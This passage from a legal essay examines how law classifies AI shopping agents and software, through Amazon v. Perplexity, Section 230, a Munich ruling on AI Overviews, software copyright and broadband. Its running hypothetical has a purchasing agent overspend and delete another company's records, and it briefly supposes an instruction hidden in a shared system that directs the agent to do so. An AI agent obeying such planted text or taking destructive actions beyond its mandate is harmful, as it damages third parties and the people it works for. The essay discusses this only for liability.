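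Amazon described Perplexity's use of AI agents in its store as a break-in. In October 2025, Amazon's lawyer demanded that Perplexity stop using the agents to "covertly intrude" into the store (Kaba, *Demand to Cease and Desist*, 2025). Amazon sued in November under the CFAA and a similar California statute, arguing that trespass with code is no more lawful than trespass with a lockpick (complaint quoted in Insurance Journal, *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool*, 2025). Perplexity's lawyers used the same burglary comparison in its defense, arguing that Congress had aimed the CFAA at "breaking and entering", not at shopping (Bloomberg Law, *Ninth Circuit Weighs AI Shopping Fraud Case*, 2026).

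More comparisons followed, and most of them were about who was acting:

- A mail bomb. Amazon argued that Perplexity's servers directed the assistant through the customer's computer, so Perplexity could no more deny access than a bomber could blame the postman. Perplexity replied that customers were not deliverymen, because they were the ones who started and directed the assistant. MediaPost's *Perplexity Presses Appeals Court To Scrap Amazon Ban* reports both arguments.
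- A browser. According to MediaPost's *Perplexity Battles Amazon Over Shopping Agent Ban*, Perplexity argued that it no more accesses Amazon when someone uses Comet than Apple does when someone uses Safari.
- A delivery app. Amazon compared Comet to services that order from restaurants on customers' behalf, and argued that such services should operate openly and let a business refuse to take part.
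- An employee. Perplexity accused Amazon of not believing in customers' right "to hire labor", Customer Experience Dive reported.

The employee comparison was good publicity but would have been a risky legal argument. A shop can turn away an assistant sent by a customer, even if the customer is welcome. If Comet's assistant is like a person the customer sends, Amazon can reasonably ask whether to admit it. That question wouldn't arise if the assistant were like the Safari browser, because the customer would be the only visitor.

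In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, finding strong evidence that Perplexity had entered customers' accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. The finding followed from *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains the rule in that case: a platform can revoke an outside company's access even if users have given that company their passwords, and continued access after a cease-and-desist letter is unauthorized.

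### How the appeals court decided

At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that a customer might be giving Perplexity a key that Perplexity then used to enter Amazon's computers. "Much of this case turns on the proper analogy," Tung added, according to Brittain in *US appeals court tests limits of 1986 computer fraud law*. Another judge on the panel, John Hinderaker, said the 1986 Act was "not really built" to consider AI.

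On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit panel lifted the injunction. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) says this was the first federal appeals court to consider how the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to AI agents. The court reasoned in three steps that Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers.

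It began with the text of the Act, which punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, and "whoever" means a person. The assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The assistant therefore can't be the one that accessed Amazon, but Perplexity could be, because the statutory definition of "whoever" includes companies, and a company can act by using a tool.

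The court therefore had to decide what counts as access. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the court drew on *Van Buren*, where access means entering a computer system or part of one.

The court based its answer on Comet's design. The browser runs on the customer's computer and requests pages from Amazon like any other browser. The assistant takes screenshots of what the customer would see and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's. The court held that receiving screenshots and sending instructions did not amount to entering Amazon's computers, so the customer, not Perplexity, had accessed them. In *Power Ventures*, the court had assumed that the outside company accessed Facebook's servers and had mainly considered whether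 it had permission.

The claim under the California statute failed too. The statute defines access more broadly and covers people who cause it, but the court still concluded that the customer was the relevant person. The court also relied on the rule of lenity, under which judges resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. On Amazon's reading, customers might have committed a crime by using an AI-assisted browser.

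The ruling therefore rests mainly on statutory text and the way Comet is built. Place matters because the Court in *Van Buren* had defined "access" as a kind of entry, so the judges asked who had entered. The panel did not visibly rely on agency law. It did not ask whether the assistant had authority to act for the customer, or whether Amazon had to accept a customer's representative. The judges also did not decide between the competing analogies that Tung had thought so important, and Rijo notes that they left the comparison with Safari unresolved.

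The judges weighed interests openly. They wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. This gives limited support to the idea that courts balance commercial interests in such cases, because American judges must consider such effects before granting any preliminary injunction. The judges in this case had already decided that Amazon was likely to lose on the statute.

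### Does the customer's permission reach the agent?

ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) explains that the court considered whose technology accesses Amazon's computers, rather than whether Perplexity had authorization. The court did not decide whether a customer's permission carries over to an AI agent. If the customer is the one accessing Amazon, with the agent as a tool, the customer's own permission is enough and does not have to carry over to the agent.

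The question would return for an agent that logs in from its developer's servers. The developer would then look much more like the company in *Power Ventures*, and a customer's password might not protect it once the retailer had objected. Two agents could buy the same kettle on the same instruction, yet only one developer might face liability under an anti-hacking law, because of where its software ran. That distinction follows from the word "access" and has little to do with how much trouble either agent causes the retailer.

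Eric Goldman, a law professor whose comments accompany McCarthy's post, expects courts to look closely at what AI companies do to help their users. A company that does enough would itself become the one accessing the site, though nobody has yet defined how much is enough. Goldman recalls a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against RMG, a company that supplied ticket brokers with software and relayed their requests through many internet addresses to avoid blocks. Amazon might similarly succeed against Perplexity on some other legal theory.

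The panel left room for that. It said it was not creating any "new legal regime governing agentic AI" and did not rule on tort claims. A footnote preserved Amazon's power to regulate its users through its terms of service. HaystackID adds that Amazon's computer-access claims continue in the trial court, since the panel decided only how likely they were to succeed.

### Back to contract

The full Ninth Circuit declined to rehear the case on 10 September. Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon had also just blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, from its store, objecting that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had already said Muse cannot see passwords. A timeline updated on 29 November in Everything-PR's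 *Ninth Circuit Sides With Perplexity Over Amazon* (2026) lists no later ruling.

Constantin describes both of Amazon's moves as relying on contract law rather than hacking law. Customers who sent Muse to Amazon saw a message that access by an unauthorized AI agent broke conditions they had agreed to. LinkedIn eventually beat hiQ on contract grounds, but the argument is more awkward for Amazon because hiQ had itself broken LinkedIn's user agreement, whereas Amazon's message was about a promise made by its customers. Amazon will not want to sue its customers, so it would need to show that Perplexity also accepted the terms or wrongfully induced customers to break them.

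An ordinary trespass claim looks difficult in California. After *Hamidi*, Amazon would have to show that Comet impairs the functioning of its computers, and an assistant that loads pages through a customer's browser probably burdens them about as much as the customer would. Amazon may care most about lost advertising and a worse shopping experience, but those harms are closer to the distraction of Intel's employees than to the overloading of a server.

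Goldman sees good arguments on both sides of the wider dispute. If websites can enforce every restriction in their terms, ordinary people may break the law by visiting a site without checking whether they are allowed to. But website operators need some power to keep hostile software out, and Amazon had made its wishes clear.

The August ruling could itself become path-dependent. Ropes & Gray advises AI companies that designs in which the user's device contacts other companies' systems carry less risk under the Act. If developers follow that advice, many agents will run on customers' devices partly because of one decision about one browser, and a later court that wanted a different rule would have to disrupt those designs. This is an early stage of what Hathaway calls increasing returns. The process may not go much further, because the panel confined its decision to the facts before it and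 the Supreme Court or Congress could still change the rule. Reversal would be difficult because of the products developers had already built, and the words "a tool, not a person" would add little to that difficulty.

### The restocking order

Suppose the third company argues that the firm's purchasing agent trespassed when it deleted the company's records and caused a $100,000 loss. The harm requirement is less of an obstacle than it was for Intel, because the company lost records it needed. Ownership is a bigger problem. The server belongs to the operator of the shared inventory system, so the third company would have to persuade a court that the records themselves were its chattels. It would also have to show that somebody intended to interfere with them, and the firm only meant to restock. Negligence is still the more promising claim.

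The anti-hacking statute would depend largely on the gates:

- If the shared system let every account delete everything, the gate was up. The firm would be hard to describe as an intruder, even if the operator's terms told customers to leave one another's records alone.
- If the agent found a way round a restriction, the gate was down. By the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, the firm would probably be the one who accessed the records if the agent worked through the firm's own computer, and the developer might be if the agent connected from the developer's servers. The third company would still have to prove that one of them did so intentionally.

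Thinking of the internet as a place hardly helps resolve the dispute over the $40,000 order. The Ninth Circuit's view that the user acts through the agent resembles the electronic-transactions rule that makes the order the firm's own, but the panel limited its holding to computer access. If the supplier's website had banned AI agents, the supplier would have a reason to refuse the order, but the firm should not be able to avoid paying by citing a ban it broke.

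## Classifications of software and online services written into law

Statutory classifications are generally harder to undo than court rulings like those on computer trespass, but some have lasted much longer than others. US law on online services still uses a word from a 1996 Act, and copyright law has treated software as a literary work for more than 40 years. Broadband internet access has switched repeatedly between two legal categories since 2000.

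### A library and a newspaper

American defamation law has traditionally tied a business's liability for other people's words to how much control it has over them. A newspaper publisher can be liable for a defamatory article without knowing what was in it. A distributor, such as a bookshop or library, is liable only if it knew or had reason to know of the defamation. A telephone company, as a mere carrier, is generally not liable for what callers say. When people began to sue online services, judges had to decide which of these businesses a service resembled.

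In *Cubby, Inc. v. CompuServe Inc* (1991), a competitor of the newsletter Rumorville sued CompuServe over statements in the newsletter, which CompuServe carried in a forum managed by an outside contractor. A federal court in New York called CompuServe's service "in essence an electronic, for-profit library" and held that CompuServe could be liable only if it knew or had reason to know of the statements. *The CompuServe Case* (1992), a commentary by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, welcomed the decision. It reasoned that people expect a publisher, but not a bookseller, to read everything before publication. It excluded one service, Prodigy, from this reasoning.

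The brokerage Stratton Oakmont sued the online service Prodigy over messages on its financial bulletin board that accused the firm of criminal fraud. Prodigy had marketed itself as a family service and likened itself to a newspaper. It screened messages automatically for offensive language and appointed "Board Leaders" who could delete them. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York trial judge held that these choices made Prodigy a publisher. The judge also found that the Board Leader was Prodigy's legal agent, despite a clause to the contrary in their contract.

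The two judges largely agreed. The judge in *Stratton Oakmont* endorsed *Cubby* and thought that bulletin boards should generally count as bookshops or libraries. Both rulings depended on editorial control, and the comparisons mostly expressed what the judges had found about it. Together, however, the rulings gave online services a reason not to moderate, because a service that removed some offensive messages risked liability for all the messages it left up, and Prodigy's users were posting 60,000 a day.

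Stratton Oakmont dropped its $200 million suit in October 1995 and agreed not to oppose Prodigy's attempt to overturn the ruling, according to RCFP's *Broker drops suit against Prodigy over anonymous statements* (1995). The U.S. Congress passed Section 230 in February 1996, before any appeal court could consider the question. The section bars courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. In the conference report on the bill, Congress named overruling *Stratton Oakmont* as one of the section's specific purposes. Congress thus rejected the result of comparing online services to newspapers, but still used the word "publisher" from that comparison.

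### Two readings of "publisher"

The choice of word soon mattered in a dispute between Kenneth Zeran and AOL. In April 1995, six days after the Oklahoma City bombing, an anonymous AOL user advertised T-shirts with tasteless slogans about the attack and gave Zeran's home telephone number as the number to call. Zeran had nothing to do with the shirts. He complained to AOL repeatedly, but new advertisements kept appearing, and by the end of the month he was getting an abusive call about every two minutes.

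In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), reproduced in OpenCasebook's *OIL Casebook Topic VII*, Zeran argued that Congress had abolished only publishers' liability, so AOL could still be liable as a distributor because he had told it about the messages. A federal appeals court held that defamation law treats distributors as a kind of publisher, so the immunity also covered distributors. The court feared that services facing liability for each message might otherwise severely restrict what people could post.

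The court could realistically have read the law more narrowly. *Zeran v. AOL* (1998), a *Journal of Internet Law* article named after the case, argued that the court was wrong. A California appeal court later revived distributor liability in *Barrett v. Rosenthal*, but the state's Supreme Court reversed that decision in 2006. The justices admitted that blanket immunity for people who knowingly repeat defamation had disturbing implications, but left any change to Congress. The European Union chose a rule closer to the one Zeran wanted, under which a company that hosts users' content can lose its protection if it fails to act after learning that the content is illegal.

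This is better evidence of path dependence than the computer-trespass cases, because it satisfies most of the four premises set out earlier. Another reading was possible, later judges followed the first one despite their doubts, and a different rule has operated elsewhere with much the same technology. The newspaper metaphor explains why the word "publisher" is in the Act, but not why the broad reading has lasted. Platforms built their businesses around that reading and lobbied to keep it, and only Congress or the US Supreme Court can now change it for the whole country. Even a reform draft from Senator Warner's office, which would remove the immunity for paid content, keeps the phrase "publisher or speaker".

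### Who wrote the AI's answer?

Section 230 protects a service only against claims over information from another "information content provider". The law defines that term as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. If a chatbot invents an accusation, the company behind it seems at least partly responsible for creating it. Reason reports that Chris Cox, who co-wrote the section as a congressman, believes a service that helped create the content gets no immunity.

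AI companies can argue from the Act's text that they have immunity. Its definition of protected services includes providers of software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", which sounds like what an AI system does when it writes a summary. But a protected service still has no immunity for content it helped to create. The argument is therefore strongest for a system that only selects or quotes other people's words, and weakest for one that adds a claim found in none of its sources.

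The few rulings so far mostly follow this line. In 2024, a federal court in California decided that X kept its immunity when it used generative AI to moderate posts, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. In two suits against Meta, the same court found that using AI to enhance or revise advertisements might fall outside the immunity. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) points out that if other courts agree, social media companies could become liable for advertising content their own AI tools produce.

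Character.AI did not invoke Section 230 when the mother of a teenage user sued it, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI defeated a defamation claim in Georgia on grounds other than Section 230, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The court held that ChatGPT's warnings meant no reasonable reader would have taken its output as fact, and that OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors showed it had not been negligent. In July 2026, Google failed to win dismissal of the activist Robby Starbuck's suit over false AI statements, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

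### The Munich judgment

A German court has decided a similar dispute without using the word "publisher". Two related publishing companies in Munich found that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, linked them to subscription traps and other scams. One summary began with "Yes" and said the business was known for dubious practices. In LG München I (2026), a judgment of 28 May, the Munich regional court granted most of the interim injunction the companies had requested. Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach of the injunction.

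German law distinguishes people who directly cause an unlawful interference from those who only contribute to it. An operator falls into the first group if a reasonable average user would think it had made the content its own. An ordinary search engine falls into the second group and has to act only after someone alerts it to an obvious violation.

The court gave several reasons for putting AI Overviews in the first group:

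- The summaries used their own wording and structure, and even advised readers what to do about the supposed scam.
- None of the linked pages connected the publishers with the dubious companies. The AI had added that connection itself.
- Only Google could influence the algorithms, and it could compare a summary with the pages behind it.
- People need search engines to use the internet, but they can manage without AI summaries.
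- Without direct liability the victims might have no remedy, because the websites had never made the accusation.

Google argued that users know they should check AI answers. The judges replied that, in press law, a newspaper can be liable for a misleading front page even if the article inside corrects it, because some people read only the front page. Their main finding did not depend on this comparison.

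The judgment is narrower than some of the coverage suggests. An injunction of this kind requires no proof of fault, so the court did not decide whether Google owed damages. The judges also left open whether Google's duty to check a summary begins only after a complaint, as the publishers had complained to Google before going to court. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that Google plans to appeal. But other German courts have taken similar positions. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) lists rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm, and the Hamm case may go to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

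American commentary returned to the old categories of carrier and publisher. In *AI and Liability*, Schneier (2026) presents the ruling as the latest dispute over that distinction, and argues that an AI that rewrites other people's words exercises editorial discretion as a newspaper does. Schneier also estimates that Google produces 16,000 wrong summaries a second, but that assumes every search generates a summary. The newspaper comparison explains the result fairly well to American readers, but the German judges reached it by asking whose statement the summary was. Section 230's definition of a content provider raises nearly the same question, so the word "publisher" probably matters less for AI output than it did in *Zeran*.

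### Software as a literary work

US copyright law classifies computer programs as literary works. The Copyright Act of 1976 defined literary works broadly enough to include anything expressed in words, numbers or symbols. A 1978 report by CONTU, a commission Congress set up in 1974 to study new technology, recommended that copyright protect computer programs, and Congress largely adopted its proposals in 1980. Courts then confirmed that programs were literary works even in machine code, which few people can read.

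One of the commissioners, the novelist John Hersey, dissented. He argued that running programs control machines and do not communicate with people as books do, so he thought programs were closer to mechanical parts.

Classifying programs as literary works gave them copyright protection automatically, without the examination for novelty that a patent requires. Protection lasted for decades, far longer than most programs are useful. It covered the programmer's expression but not the underlying ideas or methods, a distinction that is difficult to apply to a novel and harder to apply to a text whose purpose is to make something work.

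Later courts had to decide how much of a program's structure copyright protects. In *Whelan v. Jaslow* (1986), a case about software for dental laboratories, a federal appeals court protected a program's overall structure almost as if it were the plot of a play. Another appeals court narrowed that protection in *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992). Under its test, a judge first breaks the program into levels, from its general purpose down to individual lines of code. The judge then removes everything dictated by efficiency, compatibility or common practice and compares only what is left, which for many programs is little.

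Copyright law needed other workarounds because running a program copies it into the computer's memory, whereas reading a novel makes no copy. In 1993 a court held that a repair company infringed copyright by switching on a customer's computer, which loaded the operating system. Congress created an exception for repairs five years later. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the Supreme Court held that Google's reuse of about 11,500 lines of Oracle's Java code was fair use, and remarked that traditional copyright concepts are difficult to apply to programs because programs are functional.

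Lawmakers could realistically have created a special right for software instead of using copyright. The World Intellectual Property Organization published model rules for one in 1978, and Japan's trade ministry proposed a version with a much shorter term in the 1980s. In 1984, the US Congress created a ten-year right for the layout of computer chips. Japan gave up its plan under pressure from the United States, whose software companies wanted the long and automatic protection that copyright already gave them in many countries.

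Treaties then made the choice very hard to reverse. Since the mid-1990s, members of the World Trade Organization have had to protect programs as literary works. Congress could not replace copyright in software with a shorter special right without breaching that obligation. Of the classifications considered here, this is probably the clearest case of path dependence. The metaphor gave copyright's supporters an existing law to extend, but organised interests and treaties have kept the classification in place. Judges have meanwhile removed much of its practical effect.

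### Software as goods

The same program can be a literary work in a copyright case and goods in a contract case. Nearly every American state has adopted Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales of goods and defines them as movable things. In *Advent Systems v. Unisys* (1991), a British company sued over a failed agreement to sell its document-management system in the United States. The trial judge treated the deal as mainly for services, but the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania and neighbouring states held that software was goods.

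The court compared a program to music. A live performance is not goods, but a recording of it is, just as a professor's lecture becomes goods when printed as a book. The judges also argued on practical grounds that software had become commercially important and that businesses would benefit from uniform rules.

Those rules include an implied warranty of merchantability, a promise that the goods are fit for their ordinary purpose, which buyers can enforce without proving that the seller was careless. But Article 2 lets sellers disclaim the warranty and limit what buyers can recover, and software companies routinely do both. In *Mortenson v. Timberline* (2000), a bug in a bidding program led a construction company to submit a bid $1.95 million too low. Washington's highest court enforced a licence term that limited the company's remedy to roughly the price of the software.

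The comparison with a recording worked while software came on disks. It is less convincing for a download, and even less so for a program that stays on the vendor's servers, which many lawyers regard as a service. When a deal mixes goods and services, courts often ask which predominates.

Legislators have tried to replace the classification of software as goods. A model law for computer information transactions was completed in 1999, but only Virginia and Maryland adopted it. Consumer groups and many business customers thought it favoured software vendors, and a few states passed laws to stop its terms from applying to their residents. Its sponsors stopped promoting it in 2003. These groups preserved the old classification by blocking the new one, although few of them were especially attached to calling software goods.

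Britain's Consumer Rights Act 2015 made "digital content" a category of its own, separate from goods and services. Consumers still get much the same promises as they do for goods, including satisfactory quality and fitness for purpose. The EU instead included software in its definition of a product for liability purposes. These examples suggest that the word "goods" matters less than whether a customer gets a warranty and whether the vendor can exclude it.

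### Broadband's changing category

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 created two categories that broadband could fit. A "telecommunications service" carries users' information without changing it, as a telephone line does. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) can regulate such a service as a common carrier, which must serve everyone without unreasonable discrimination. An "information service" lets users obtain, store or process information, and faces much lighter regulation. The dispute over net neutrality, the principle that providers should not block or slow particular websites, has largely been about which category applies to broadband.

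| Date | Who decided | Result |
|---|---|---|
| June 2000 | Ninth Circuit appeals court | Cable broadband includes a telecommunications service |
| March 2002 | FCC, Republican majority | Cable broadband is an information service |
| June 2005 | Supreme Court | The FCC's 2002 choice is reasonable and stands |
| August 2005 | FCC, Republican chairman | Broadband over telephone lines is also an information service |
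| February 2015 | FCC, Democratic majority, 3–2 | Broadband is a telecommunications service |
| December 2017 | FCC, Republican majority, 3–2 | Broadband is an information service |
| April 2024 | FCC, Democratic majority, 3–2 | Broadband is a telecommunications service |
| January 2025 | Sixth Circuit appeals court | Broadband is an information service |

In the Supreme Court's 2005 *Brand X* case, the majority compared broadband to a car. A dealer offers customers a car, not an engine and a chassis, and a cable company likewise offers internet access, not a separate transmission line. Justice Scalia, dissenting, compared the cable company to a pizzeria that delivers, which offers delivery as well as pizza. Both comparisons are reasonable, but neither settled broadband's classification for long. From 2015 to 2024, FCC commissioners' party predicted their votes on the classification much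 better than any analogy did.

Broadband was easier to reclassify than software for several reasons. Both labels were already in the statute, so three commissioners could switch between them without going to Congress. Under *Chevron* deference, courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law, even if the agency had previously read it differently. The FCC also declined to use some of its strongest powers in 2015, including the power to set prices, so providers did not have to rebuild their businesses at each change. Finally, broadband had powerful interests on both sides, since providers opposed common-carrier status and many websites and consumer groups supported it, whereas on software the copyright lobby had no opponent of comparable strength.

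In June 2024 the Supreme Court abandoned *Chevron* deference in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, so the Sixth Circuit interpreted the 1996 Act itself. It concluded that broadband is an information service because providers offer users the ability to obtain information, and it set aside the FCC's 2024 order. A future Democratic majority at the FCC could not simply reverse that reading. The category may now last, but that would be because agencies have less power to interpret statutes, since the car and pizzeria analogies are no more persuasive than they were in 2005.

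A legislature that is unsure how to classify AI agents could let a regulator move them between categories. This would make an early mistake easier to correct, but businesses may face new rules after each election. The legislature could reduce that risk by requiring evidence for a change, such as incident reports, and by giving companies time to adapt.

### The restocking order

Classifying software as goods could help the firm recover some of its loss on the $40,000 order. If a court treated the purchasing agent as goods, the firm could argue that software that misreads a supplier's page and spends eight times its budget is not fit for the ordinary purpose of buying stock. If the firm had to keep the stock and could resell it for only $28,000, it could claim the $12,000 difference from the developer.

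The developer would have a good reply if the agent runs on its servers, because a court may then decide that the firm bought a service. In that case, the firm would probably have to show that the developer breached the contract's own terms or failed to take reasonable care. The developer could also rely on its terms, which probably disclaim the warranty and cap its liability. If the cap is one year's subscription of $1,200, the firm can recover no more than that under either classification, unless the court refuses to enforce the cap. The firm should therefore negotiate the cap before considering how the agent would be classified.

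The third company, which lost $100,000, has no contract with the developer and would struggle to rely on a sales warranty. Section 230 should not stop it from suing in negligence, because deleting records is not publishing someone else's information. The developer might have a slightly better argument if another user had hidden an instruction in the shared system to delete the records, since that instruction would be someone else's information. But the third company would be suing over the deletion and the permissions that made it possible, and a court could hold the developer liable for those without treating it as the instruction's publisher.
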